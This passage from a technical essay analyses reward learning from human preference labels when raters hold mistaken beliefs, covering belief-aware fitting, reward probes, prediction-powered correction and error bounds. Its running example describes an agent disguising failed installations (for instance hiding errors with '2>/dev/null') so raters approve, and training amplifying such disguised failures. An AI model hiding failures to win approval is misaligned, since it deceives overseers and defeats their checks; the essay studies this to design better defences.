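$$L(G) = -\sum_i \log \sigma\Big(\sum_s B_i(s \mid o_i^{+})\,G(s) - \sum_s B_i(s \mid o_i^{-})\,G(s)\Big).$$

The observations $o_i^{+}$ and $o_i^{-}$ are what the rater saw of the preferred episode and the other one. The program does not use what actually happened in either episode.

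The formula takes $B_i$ to be the rater's own uncertainty. If the language model instead gives a chance $q_i$ that the rater was convinced the installation worked, and otherwise convinced that it failed, the probability of preferring the clean log to the reference is

$$q_i\,\sigma(G_{\text{worked}} - G_{\text{ref}}) + (1-q_i)\,\sigma(G_{\text{failed}} - G_{\text{ref}}).$$

The loss is then minus the logarithm of that probability, or of 1 minus it if the rater chose the reference.

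In the 100-episode example, the labels show only that $0.9\,G_{\text{worked}} + 0.1\,G_{\text{failed}} = 0.8$, which many pairs of returns satisfy. To choose one pair, the program needs other comparisons, such as ones where the log openly shows a failure. If raters prefer an open failure to the reference 27% of the time, and we assume they dislike open and hidden failures equally, then a failure has a return of −1 and a success has a return of 1.

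Ordinary fitting can use the comparisons with open failures too, but 30 of its labels seem to show that hidden failures are worth 0.8. Belief-aware fitting treats those 30 labels as mostly about successes, so they no longer contradict what raters think of failures.

The following table shows the returns that each method would estimate from many labels in these proportions.

| Method | Hidden failures' share of the weight | Return of a success | Return of a hidden failure |
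|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all labels | 30% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Halve the weight of flagged labels | 24% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Drop flagged labels | 14% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Return flagged labels with the full record | 30% | 0.84 | −0.43 |
| Belief-aware fitting | 30% | 1 | −1 |

Belief-aware fitting recovers the true values because the example supplies exactly the right beliefs. Returning labels to the raters gets the sign right even though they recheck only 35 episodes, provided they accept what the record shows. The estimate for hidden failures falls short of −1 because nine of these failures were never flagged.

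Belief-aware fitting also gives some raters more influence than others, even though the formula contains no weights. If $v$ is the value of a working installation and $-v$ that of a failed one, a rater who is 90% sure that a clean log means success has log-odds of $0.8v$, and one who is 60% sure has log-odds of $0.2v$. At $v = 1$, a label from the confident rater contains about 14 times as much information about $v$. If one group is predicted to be unsure more often, its values will count for less.

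### The reward-probe proposal

The loss above requires the rater's beliefs as a list of possible episodes with a probability for each. Lang and Forré propose replacing that list with a language model's internal representation, which is the long series of numbers the model computes from its input before it produces any words.

One method starts with a capable model that can read whole episodes. The developers make a second version of this model that is meant to represent an observation as the rater understands it. They then train a linear reward probe on the second version. The probe multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and outputs the sum. Training adjusts the weights so that the output matches the rater's scores, or predicts the rater's choices if the data are comparisons.

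Finally, the developers use the same weights in the first version, which reads the whole episode. Its output is an estimate of what the rater would think of the episode if they understood it fully, and the developers train the AI system on that estimate.

Suppose the representation had only two numbers, one for "worked" and one for "failed". The version that imitates the rater represents a clean log as (0.9, 0.1) and an open failure as (0, 1). The rater scores them 0.8 and −1, so the probe learns weights of 1 and −1. The version that reads the whole episode represents a hidden failure as (0, 1), so the probe gives it −1, even though no rater who labeled a hidden failure knew it was one.

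Real representations contain thousands of numbers, and a single number need not match any human concept. The theory only requires that fixed weighted sums of these numbers match the rater's concepts, and nobody has to find those sums. Lang and Forré cite much evidence that language models represent many human concepts linearly. The full-information version also has to be capable enough to recognize the failure, since the probe can't penalize something the representation leaves out.

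Lang and Forré call imitating the rater the most speculative part of their proposal, and they suggest three ways to do it. The simplest is to hide from the model whatever the interface hid from the rater. The same model can then serve as both versions, and the only change from ordinary practice is that the learned reward is trained on observations instead of whole episodes. This method doesn't require predicting the rater's beliefs, but it assumes that the model understands the visible part no better than the rater does. That assumption would fail for many raters if a log contained `2>/dev/null`, because the model would know that this discards error messages and they would not.

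Another option is a belief prompt, such as Lang and Forré's "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator". To make the model imitate a particular rater instead of an average person, developers would have to add information about that rater, such as beliefs they reported about earlier episodes. Developers could also fine-tune the model to imitate the rater.

Lang and Forré doubt that such imitation reaches the internal representation. A model can write what a mistaken person would write while its representation still reflects the truth. They cite research in which a linear probe could sometimes detect whether a statement was true even when the model wrote something false. If that happened here, the model would answer "it worked" while representing the log as one that hides errors. The probe would then learn that raters like hidden errors, which is the mistake the proposal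 is meant to prevent. As evidence on the other side, they cite a model trained to predict people's behavior in experiments, whose internal representations could predict the brain activity of people doing the same task.

The last suggestion is to use an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, which might share the rater's blind spots because it is less capable. It might well have different ones, as the simulated students of Soós and colleagues did. The probe's weights are also useful only if each of its inputs means the same thing in both versions of the model, and training may change those meanings.

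A brief search found no test of the reward-probe proposal. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) also combines beliefs with preference data, but those beliefs appear to be the learning system's estimates of a hidden state, not the rater's beliefs about an episode.

Lang and Forré suggest starting with simulated raters whose beliefs the researchers know exactly, in environments small enough to calculate the ambiguity. They would check the imitation with sparse autoencoders, which translate a model's internal representation into features people can read. Researchers could train one on the full-information model, apply it to the imitating version, and see whether the features it finds for a clean log match what the rater believed.

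They also suggest training the probe only on episodes for which the model represents the rater's beliefs correctly. Developers have a better reason to leave out a label when the model gets the rater's beliefs wrong than when the rater was mistaken. If developers know what a mistaken rater believed, the label is still good evidence of what the rater values.

### Correcting many predictions with a few answers

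Developers can ask a random sample of raters what they believed and use the answers to correct estimates based on thousands of predicted beliefs. This method, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference, doesn't require any assumptions about how accurate the predictions are (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, *Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023).

Suppose a language model predicts beliefs for 10,000 labels on clean logs, and its average predicted chance that the rater thought the installation worked is 90%. The developers also ask 200 other raters, chosen at random. Of these, 78% say they thought it worked, while the model's average prediction for the same raters is 88%. The predictions for this sample are 10 points too high, so the developers subtract 10 points from 90% and get 80%. This is 2 points higher than the estimate from the answers alone, because the model predicts slightly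 more doubt among the raters in the sample than among the rest.

With the best possible weighting, predictions reduce the variance of the estimate by a fraction roughly equal to the square of their correlation with the answers. Peng and colleagues' digital twins had an average correlation of 0.197, at which 200 answers combined with predictions would be worth about as much as 208 answers alone. At 0.86, the correlation of the better model in the ten-rater example, 200 answers would be worth about 770.

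Weak predictions can make an estimate worse. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, for normally distributed data, predictions help only if their correlation with the answers exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of answers. For 20 answers the threshold is 0.24, which is higher than the twins' average correlation.

The standard method also assumes that the raters developers ask are a random sample of those they want to draw conclusions about. Asking only when the model is unsure breaks this assumption. Developers can correct for uneven sampling if they know each label's chance of selection. For example, if they ask about 10% of the unsure cases and 1% of the others, each answer should count 10 times in the first group and 100 times in the second. Weighting can't correct the sample if the raters who skimmed the log also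 skip the question, because the developers don't know who skimmed.

The correction also requires answers that were not used to train the predictor. Otherwise the predictor looks more accurate on those raters than it is on everyone else, and the correction is too small. Song and colleagues showed on a housing dataset that reusing training data this way made confidence intervals too narrow. Like the calibration methods, this method reproduces any distortion in the answers.

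Fitting a reward is more complicated than estimating an average, because the predicted belief is an input to the fit. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, describe a method for such cases called predict-then-debias. Developers would estimate $v$, the value of a working installation, in three ways:

$$\hat v = \hat v_{\text{many, predicted}} + \big(\hat v_{\text{few, stated}} - \hat v_{\text{few, predicted}}\big).$$

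Suppose the many labels with predicted beliefs give an estimate of 1.30. For the few raters who were asked what they believed, the estimate is 1.05 with those answers and 1.35 with predicted beliefs. The predictions inflate the estimate by 0.30 in this group, and subtracting that from 1.30 gives a corrected estimate of 1.00. In experiments with real data, Kluger and colleagues found that estimates based on uncorrected predictions were sometimes off by a third or more.

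This method suits a reward with a few features. A probe with thousands of weights would need far more stated beliefs, since the correction for each weight depends only on the small sample. For larger models, developers can correct the loss instead of the finished estimate. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to preference labels written by a language model. It calculates the DPO loss on many AI-written labels, then subtracts the average gap between the loss with AI labels and the loss with human labels on a smaller set of pairs that have both. In tests on summaries, dialogue and the sentiment of texts, the results came close to training on all the available clean labels.

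A version for beliefs would use the belief-aware loss $\ell$:

$$L(G) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{many}} \ell(G;\hat B_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{few}} \big[\ell(G;\hat B_i) - \ell(G;B_i)\big].$$

Here $\hat B_i$ is a predicted belief, $B_i$ is a stated one, and $N$ and $n$ are the sizes of the two groups. Kluger and colleagues warn that when the predicted quantity is an input, a corrected loss of this kind may have several minima, so an optimizer can converge to the wrong one.

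All these corrections apply to quantities estimated from many labels. They can improve the estimate of what a working installation is worth, but they can't show what a particular rater believed about a particular log.

### Returning labels to raters

Showing a rater the missing evidence and asking again replaces a prediction about the rater with the rater's own judgment, but it is slow. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who checked an AI system's answers were paid $17.50 a question and asked to spend about 20 minutes on each. OpenAI's backflip rater made a choice about every four seconds, or about 300 choices in 20 minutes.

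Quick labels are still more cost-effective when raters understand what they see. But in the 100-episode example, the estimated return of a hidden failure stays near 0.8 however many quick labels the developers collect. Thirty careful labels on hidden failures would give an estimate near −1, with a standard error of about 0.4, if the raters accept the evidence. At Recchia and colleagues' rates, those labels would take ten hours and cost $525. Raters could give 9,000 quick labels in the same time, which would reduce the standard error but not the bias.

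Flags help developers decide which episodes to spend time on. Of the 35 flagged episodes in the example, 21 (60%) are hidden failures, compared with 30% in a random selection. Most of that improvement comes from the record of what happened. The predicted belief only helps developers skip raters who already suspected the failure. If eight of ten raters missed the failure, perfect belief predictions would save a fifth of the work.

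More evidence doesn't always correct a mistaken belief. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong. This happened even in a group that received a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Giving people a list of questions to research did not improve their accuracy, though experts thought only about 40% of those questions were likely to help.

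The research helped somewhat, since people moved less toward GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. The task was also harder than reviewing most returned labels would be. The freelancers had to find the evidence themselves in unfamiliar fields, while developers who hold the full record can show a rater the exact line where the installation failed. The depth cues in the robot-hand case, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also recounts, were similarly direct evidence. Telling raters to study the log again is closer to what the freelancers did.

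When no single line shows which reading is right, developers could show the rater the case for both. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed questions with a chatbot, and half first read arguments for both possible answers. This didn't improve accuracy overall, but an exploratory analysis found that those who had read both sides were more often right when the chatbot was wrong. For a returned label, the rater might see the best evidence that the installation worked next to the best evidence that it failed.

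A rater who has already chosen an episode may also look for reasons to stand by that choice. A new rater has no earlier choice to defend, but their label reflects their own values rather than the original rater's. If developers replace one group's labels more often than another's, they change whose preferences the reward reflects, just as they would by dropping the labels. Developers can instead show the original rater the episode in a new comparison, with the evidence visible from the start. This keeps that rater's values in the data without asking them to admit a mistake.

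## How errors in predicted beliefs bias the learned reward

Belief-aware fitting needs accurate predictions of what the rater believed, and a language model will get some of them wrong. The program uses the predicted belief to interpret each label, so an error in that belief becomes an error in what the rater seems to value.

### One wrong number

In the installation example, a rater who is 90% sure that a clean log means success prefers it to the reference with log-odds of 0.8. If the predictor outputs $p$ instead of 90%, the program estimates the value of a working installation as

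$$\hat v = \frac{0.8}{2p-1}.$$

| Predicted belief that it worked | Estimated value (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 |
| 90% | 1 |
| 80% | 1.33 |
| 60% | 4 |
| 50% | none |
| 40% | −4 |
| 10% | −1 |

Overestimating this rater's confidence causes an error of at most 0.2 in the learned value. Underestimating it causes a much larger error, because only a very large value can account for a fairly clear preference in someone who was supposedly almost undecided. If the predicted confidence is below 50%, the learned value changes sign, as if the rater had expected a failure and liked it.

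Inflating the value of a successful installation still leaves success ranked above failure, but it distorts the trade-off between installations and everything else the agent does. The rater values turning a failure into a success at 2, but a program given the 60% prediction infers a value of 8. An agent trained on that reward would delete a file the rater values at 3 to make the installation work.

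Other comparisons can prevent the change of sign. Suppose comparisons with open failures fix the value of a failure at −1, as in the 100-episode example. The clean-log labels then imply that a success is worth $(1.8-p)/p$, which is 2 at a prediction of 60% and 3.5 at 40%. The value of success is still inflated, but the program no longer infers that raters like failures. This protection depends on raters disliking hidden failures about as much as open ones.

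### Random and systematic errors

A real predictor makes many different errors, and they don't simply cancel. Suppose again that a working installation is worth 1 and a hidden failure −1, and that raters are on average 75% sure that a clean log means success. The table below shows what the program would estimate from unlimited labels.

| What raters believe | What the predictor outputs | Estimated value |
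|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% for everyone | 1 |
| 75% | 95% for everyone | 0.56 |
| 75% | 55% for everyone | 5 |
| 75% | 95% or 55%, at random | 0.61 |
| Half 95%, half 55% | 75% for everyone | 0.96 |
| Half 95%, half 55% | 95% and 55%, each for the wrong half | 0.21 |

The estimate is five times the true value when all the predictions are 20 points too low, but it shrinks to 0.61 when they are 20 points off in random directions. It shrinks because labels with confident predictions influence the fit most, and with random errors those are the labels whose predictions are too high. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation, and collecting more labels doesn't remove it.

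A predictor that outputs 75% for everyone does much better when half of the raters are 95% sure and half are 55% sure. It is 20 points off for every rater, yet the estimate is 0.96, because 75% is the correct average for the raters who receive that prediction. A predictor that distinguishes between raters incorrectly is therefore worse than one that predicts the average for everyone, if the goal is to estimate a value that all raters share. This is a good reason to shrink individual predictions toward the average unless a test on stated beliefs has shown that they are informative.

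### What the known errors would do

The curse of knowledge could do the most damage. A language model that recognizes that `2>/dev/null` hides error messages may predict that raters were 10% sure of success when they were 90% sure. The program then treats their mistaken approvals as informed and estimates the value of a working installation at −1, when the true value is +1. Ordinary fitting also overrates hidden failures, but it gives them the same return as successes with the same log, whereas the faulty correction ranks them above successes.

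The digital twins' favorable view of technology suggests the opposite error, in which the predictor overestimates how trusting raters are. If a rater is 60% sure that the installation worked and the predictor outputs 90%, a working installation seems to be worth 0.25 instead of 1. Developers who drop labels from raters predicted to have been fooled would also lose sound approvals. Suppose 100 raters approve an episode in which the installation failed, and 20 of them noticed the failure but liked how the agent restored the old version afterward. If the predictor classifies all 100 as fooled, developers will discard those 20 labels, which may be their best evidence about how an agent should handle a failure.

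When predicted beliefs stay too close to the average, differences in what raters believed show up in the learned reward as differences in what they value. In the table above, predicting 75% for everyone gave nearly the right value overall. But if developers fit the trusting and doubtful halves separately, a working installation appears to be worth 1.8 to the trusting raters and 0.2 to the doubtful ones, when it is worth 1 to both. Similarly, if raters believe clean installation logs more readily than clean data-analysis logs and the predictions don't reflect this, the learned reward for successful data analysis will be too low.

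Stereotyped predictions can bias the learned reward against whole groups. Suppose two groups are both 75% sure, but the model outputs 95% for the group it classes as less technical and 75% for the other. Working installations then seem to matter about half as much to the first group (0.56 against 1), so the reward gives its preference too little weight when the two groups' interests conflict. The average belief error across all raters is only 10 points, which hides the 20-point error for the first group.

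### Guarantees for small errors

Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to small errors in the inferred returns, provided that there is no ambiguity. They arrange the beliefs in a matrix $\mathbf{B}$, with a row for each observation and a column for each episode. The developers use a slightly wrong matrix that differs from $\mathbf{B}$ by at most $\rho$, and choose the return function $\tilde G$ that comes closest to explaining the labels. Then

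$$\|\tilde G - G\| \le \rho\,\|G\|\,XY\,(12XY^2+1).$$

Here $Y$ is the size of $\mathbf{B}$, restricted to the return functions that sums of state rewards can produce, and $X$ is the size of the inverse of $\mathbf{B}^T\mathbf{B}$ under the same restriction. $X$ is large when $\mathbf{B}$ is nearly singular, so that quite different returns would lead to nearly the same labels. The bound applies only for $\rho$ up to a limit given in the proof.

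The paper gives a simpler bound for the case where there are as many observations as episodes and $\mathbf{B}$ is invertible. If $\rho \le 1/(2\|\mathbf{B}^{-1}\|)$, the error in any policy's average return is at most $2\rho\,\|\mathbf{B}\|\,\|G\|\,\|\mathbf{B}^{-1}\|^2$.

A small example has two outcomes, success (worth 1) and failure (worth −1), and two logs. The rater believes success has probability $b$ after the clean log and $1-b$ after the log with a warning. The size of the inverse is $1/(2b-1)$, the factor by which the program multiplied the log-odds in the installation example.

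| Rater's belief after the clean log | Largest error the bound allows | Bound at a given error | Actual error in the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 points | 0.88, if the prediction is 80% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 5 points | 7.1, if the prediction is 55% | 1 |

The guarantee is useful for the confident rater but nearly useless for the hesitant one. It doesn't apply to a prediction of 40% for a rater who is 90% sure, because a 50-point error is outside its range. It also doesn't cover the CUDA task, where some ambiguity would remain even if the rater's beliefs were predicted perfectly.

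The theorem treats the choice probabilities as known exactly, so it leaves out the error from having a limited number of labels. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, by Zolnouri and Cayci, includes it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the error in the reward's weights is

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\kappa\sqrt N} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa\sqrt{\zeta}} + \sqrt{\zeta}.$$

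The first term is sampling error, which falls as the number of comparisons $N$ grows and rises with the number of reward features $d$. The second contains the belief error $\varepsilon$, averaged over the steps of an episode. The last comes from $\zeta$, a small regularization constant that keeps the analysis stable when the comparisons barely distinguish some features.

More labels reduce only the first term. With the paper's choice of $\zeta$, the other two terms together are of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so halving their sum requires cutting belief error fourfold. Sampling error stops dominating once the number of labels is of order $1/\varepsilon$, so developers with a poor predictor sooner reach the point where more labels hardly help.

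The bound is more useful for showing which factors matter than for its numerical value. The factor $\kappa$ is the lowest slope of the logistic function over all possible differences in return. It is about 0.1 if the returns of any two episodes differ by at most 2, but about 0.00005 if they can differ by 10. The bound divides by $\kappa$, so a small $\kappa$ makes it very large.

The theorem also concerns the learning program's beliefs rather than the rater's, and its labels depend on what a program with the correct model would believe. One can apply the result to raters by analogy, replacing the correct belief with the rater's actual belief and the program's estimate with the predicted belief. Zolnouri and Cayci allow any method of estimating beliefs whose average error within each labeled episode stays below a known limit. They prove that their own method meets this condition by assuming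 that the influence of the system's past fades quickly. No comparable guarantee exists for language models that predict what people believed, and a low average error across all episodes wouldn't meet the condition.

### Small errors with large effects

These results seem to conflict with a theorem in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), which studies programs that infer the reward people are pursuing from their actions. For any set of recorded actions from a continuous range, the paper constructs a person who differs arbitrarily little from the program's model of people, but whose true reward is very far from the one the program infers. The recorded actions are even the ones this person was most likely to take.

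In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter determines which numbers give the highest reward. The program has to infer the parameter from one recorded choice. Its model of the person is correct except when the parameter is below 0.001, in which case the person is a billion times more drawn to numbers in a tiny interval around the recorded choice. If the interval is narrow enough, the model matches the person's behavior almost everywhere. The recorded choice is overwhelming evidence that the parameter is below 0.001, but the program can't infer this because its model omits the exception.

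Hong and colleagues consider this case contrived. They prove that, under an extra condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most $2/c$ times the average error in the model of the person, where $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. Roughly, the condition requires that making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The theorem also assumes that the data can identify the reward.

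The researchers tested this in gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Ten people played Lunar Lander and tended to misjudge gravity, crashing before they had moved far enough sideways. The program's estimate of where the players wanted to land steadily improved as the researchers moved its model of the players from near-optimal play toward how these people really played. Results were similar for simulated players who had false beliefs about the physics or overvalued immediate rewards.

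The theorems are compatible because they allow different errors. In the contrived case, the error falls exactly on the recorded choices and depends on what the person values. Lang and colleagues rule out both possibilities by assuming labels on every possible comparison and beliefs that stay the same whatever the person values. Belief-aware fitting also holds beliefs fixed, so the logarithm of each label's probability is a concave function of the returns, which rules out the billion-fold jump. This argument does not cover wishful thinking, where raters believe what they would like to be true, or the formula for raters who are fully convinced one way or the other, which is not log-concave everywhere.

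Strong log-concavity also requires $c$ to be well above zero. In the installation example, $c$ is about 14 times smaller for a rater who is 60% sure than for one who is 90% sure, and in an ambiguous task it is zero in some directions. The reassuring theorems therefore all require labels that are fairly informative about the value in question.

In practice, a dataset might have thousands of labels but only three from raters who noticed a security hole. Those three labels determine the value that the learned reward assigns to security holes. If the predictor is wrong only about what these raters believed, its average accuracy will still be excellent, but that value will be wrong.

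### When nobody corrects the beliefs

Dandekar and colleagues bound a different loss, the one that follows when a rater is wrong about how capable the system is and developers do nothing about it. Their bound therefore limits how much a correction could gain. Write $\delta$ for the rater's error about how well things would go after a certain action, compared with an ideal belief. The trained system's expected return then falls short of what the ideal belief would have produced by at most

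$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight that each step's reward has relative to the step before. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the loss is at most $10\delta$, and at 0.99 it is at most $100\delta$.

An error of size $\delta$ changes what the system learns only if it is larger than the real difference in value between two actions, so the system loses at most $\delta$ each time it makes the wrong choice. The proof assumes that raters compare single steps and make no accidental labeling mistakes, and that training follows every label exactly. The paper extends the bound to several errors by using the largest of them, which works if the errors concern different situations. But if a rater overrates one action by 0.6 and underrates its alternative by 0.6, the errors add up, and the system can lose more than 0.6 per step.

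Dandekar and colleagues also tested the effect in a simulation. An agent crosses a seven-by-seven grid toward a goal, near two cliff cells. It moves at random with some probability, and a simulated rater labels its paths while assuming a value for that probability that may be wrong. The table shows the trained agent's average return.

| Randomness the rater assumes | Real randomness 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
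|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Results were best when the rater's belief about the agent's randomness was correct, whether the real value was 0, 0.3 or 0.5. A rater who assumes too little randomness prefers paths close to the cliff, and an agent that learns from those labels keeps falling off.

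At a real randomness of 0.1, however, the correct belief scored 1.47, while the belief in a perfectly steady agent scored 3.11. The 95% confidence intervals are less than ±0.2, so chance doesn't explain the difference. The theory defines the ideal belief as the one whose labels lead to the best trained agent, and here that was not the accurate belief. When the real randomness was 0.5, a rater who assumed 0.1 did worse than one who assumed 0, even though 0.1 is closer to the truth. A predictor that leads developers to make only part of the right correction may therefore leave them worse off than no correction, at least for beliefs about capability.

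### How training magnifies the errors

These errors stay the same size until developers train a system on the learned reward. Training then shifts the mix of episodes toward those the reward overrates. In the usual setup, a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the system close to its original behavior. The best policy under that penalty produces each kind of episode in proportion to its original share times $e^{\hat G/\beta}$, where $\hat G$ is the learned return. A lower $\beta$ lets training move the system further from its original behavior.

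Suppose that 49% of the original episodes are successes and 49% are open failures, and that the learned reward correctly gives successes 1 and open failures −1. The other 2% are failures that the agent hid with a command that few raters recognize. The predictor estimates the raters' belief in success for these hidden failures at 40% when it was 90%, so the learned reward gives them 4 instead of −1.

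| Training | Share of disguised failures | Average learned return | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Light ($\beta=2$) | 12% | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Moderate ($\beta=1$) | 42% | 2.12 | 0.02 |
| Hard ($\beta=0.5$) | 94% | 3.82 | −0.89 |

Before training, the reward is correct for 98% of episodes. After hard training, it is wrong for 94% of them, although neither the reward nor the predictor has changed. Developers who watched only the learned return would see it rise steadily. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the learned reward correlates positively with true quality on ordinary outputs but is highest for the worst output, which the untrained system produces 2% of the time.

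An error that is the same for every episode does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to the true reward leaves the ranking intact, so the highest-scoring output is still the best one. Errors matter when they favor behavior that training can reach. The paper cites a case in which an automated change to a prompt raised a score for matching people's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying their wording, without making the system more precise at finding defects. It also notes that, depending on the error, true quality can rise and then fall, improve throughout, decline from the start, or dip and recover.

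The rise and fall is nevertheless the familiar pattern. Writing $K$ for the distance between the new and original behavior (the KL divergence), *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a formula of the form that Gao and colleagues fitted in 2023 to best-of-n sampling, which draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest learned return:

$$R = d_0 + d_1\sqrt{K} - d_2 K.$$

The true reward $R$ peaks at $K = (d_1/2d_2)^2$ and then falls. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the true reward also rose and then fell, though along a somewhat different curve. The same happens with DPO, sometimes before the first pass through the data is finished. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between learned and true reward grows with training strength across methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward on new human feedback slows this growth, but each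 round helps less than the one before.

The number of labels limits how hard developers can safely train. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, let a reward model with 70 billion parameters stand in for the human raters. They fitted much smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, to as many as 300,000 of its comparisons. The improvement in true reward grew roughly as

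$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that $K$ should grow in step with the logarithm of the data, because moving further from the original behavior risks exploiting the learned reward's mistakes.

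That rule is probably too optimistic for labels that rest on mistaken beliefs. The labels in these experiments were either exact or randomly noisy. Collecting more labels averages out random noise, but not a mistake that most raters, or most predictions, share.

One defense is to lower the reward wherever it is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule for doing this when developers have several plausible rewards for the same episode. The cautious return is

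$$-\beta \log\big(\text{average of } e^{-r/\beta}\big),$$

with the average taken over the plausible returns $r$. With a high $\beta$ this is close to the ordinary average, and with a low $\beta$ it is close to the lowest value.

Developers could get the plausible rewards from different belief predictors. Suppose that three predictors put the raters' belief about the disguised failures at 40%, 80% and 90%. The fitted returns are 4, −1.33 and −1, which average 0.56. At $\beta = 1$ the cautious return is −0.78, well below the 1 that all three rewards give to a success, and the agent no longer gains by disguising failures. The rule fails if all three predictors wrongly put the belief at 40%, because they then agree on a return of 4. Hahami and colleagues likewise warn that the penalty is useful only if the spread between rewards reflects real uncertainty, and they cite earlier work in which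 groups of reward models failed in the same ways.

### When correction beats leaving the data alone

Leaving the data alone has a cost too. In the installation example, ordinary fitting gives the same return to a success and to a hidden failure with the same log, when the true gap between them is $2v$. If the rater's belief is $b$ and the prediction is $p$, the corrected gap is $2v(2b-1)/(2p-1)$. This is closer to the truth than a gap of zero when

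$$0 < \frac{2b-1}{2p-1} < 2.$$

To beat no correction, the prediction has to be on the same side of 50% as the rater's real belief, and more than half as far from 50%. For a rater who is 90% sure, any prediction above 70% is good enough, and for one who is 60% sure, any prediction above 55% is.

Predictions that are too high always meet this condition if the rater thought success was more likely than not. For example, assuming that every rater fully believed the clean log requires no language model and gives a gap of 1.6 for the 90% rater, close to the true gap of 2. But for a rater who suspected a failure and whose real belief was 30%, the same assumption gives a gap of −0.8, so hidden failures get the higher reward. A belief predictor is therefore most useful for identifying raters who doubted what the log seemed to show.

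Correction also makes the estimate noisier, because dividing by a small number magnifies chance variation in the labels. With $n$ labels and a probability $P$ of preferring the clean log, the expected squared error of the corrected gap is below that of ordinary fitting when, approximately,

$$\left(\frac{2b-1}{2p-1}-1\right)^2 + \frac{1}{n\,v^2\,P(1-P)\,(2p-1)^2} < 1.$$

With perfect predictions and $v=1$, about 8 labels are enough for raters who are 90% sure, and about 100 for raters who are 60% sure. If raters are 90% sure but the prediction is 80%, the number rises from 8 to about 15.

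Most preference data also contain many labels that need no correction. Write $m$ for the share of labels that rest on a mistake, $h$ for the share of those that the predictor catches, and $f$ for the share of sound labels that it wrongly flags. If fixing a mistaken label does as much good as spoiling a sound one does harm, correction pays when

$$m\,h > (1-m)\,f.$$

The 100-episode example meets this condition, with 21 correct flags and 14 false ones. If only 5% of labels rested on a mistake, the same predictor would flag 3.5 labels per 100 correctly and 19 wrongly. Correction would then be worthwhile only if the predictor wrongly flagged under 4% of sound labels, rather than 20%. Correction is therefore most promising for kinds of episodes that often mislead people, and risky when applied to a whole dataset.

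These conditions compare errors before training. For the trained system, write $J$ for a policy's true average return and $\hat J$ for its average learned return. Training selects a policy $\hat\pi$ that scores at least as high on $\hat J$ as the truly best policy $\pi^*$, so

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The loss is at most the amount by which the learned reward underrates the best policy plus the amount by which it overrates the selected one. In the CUDA task with a 50% chance of success, ordinary fitting produced an agent that averaged 3 instead of 3.5, so a corrected reward is certain to do better only if its underrating and overrating errors add up to less than 0.5.

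Both errors concern episodes that the best policy and the newly trained one would produce, and raters may have seen few of either. Developers can get closer to the relevant comparison by training one copy of the system on the corrected reward and another on the original reward. Raters who can see the full record would then compare the two copies' new episodes. If the copy trained on the corrected reward doesn't win, a low belief error on the old episodes doesn't justify keeping the correction. A win after light training may not hold after heavier training, since the disguised failures in the example rose from 12% of episodes at first to 94% later.
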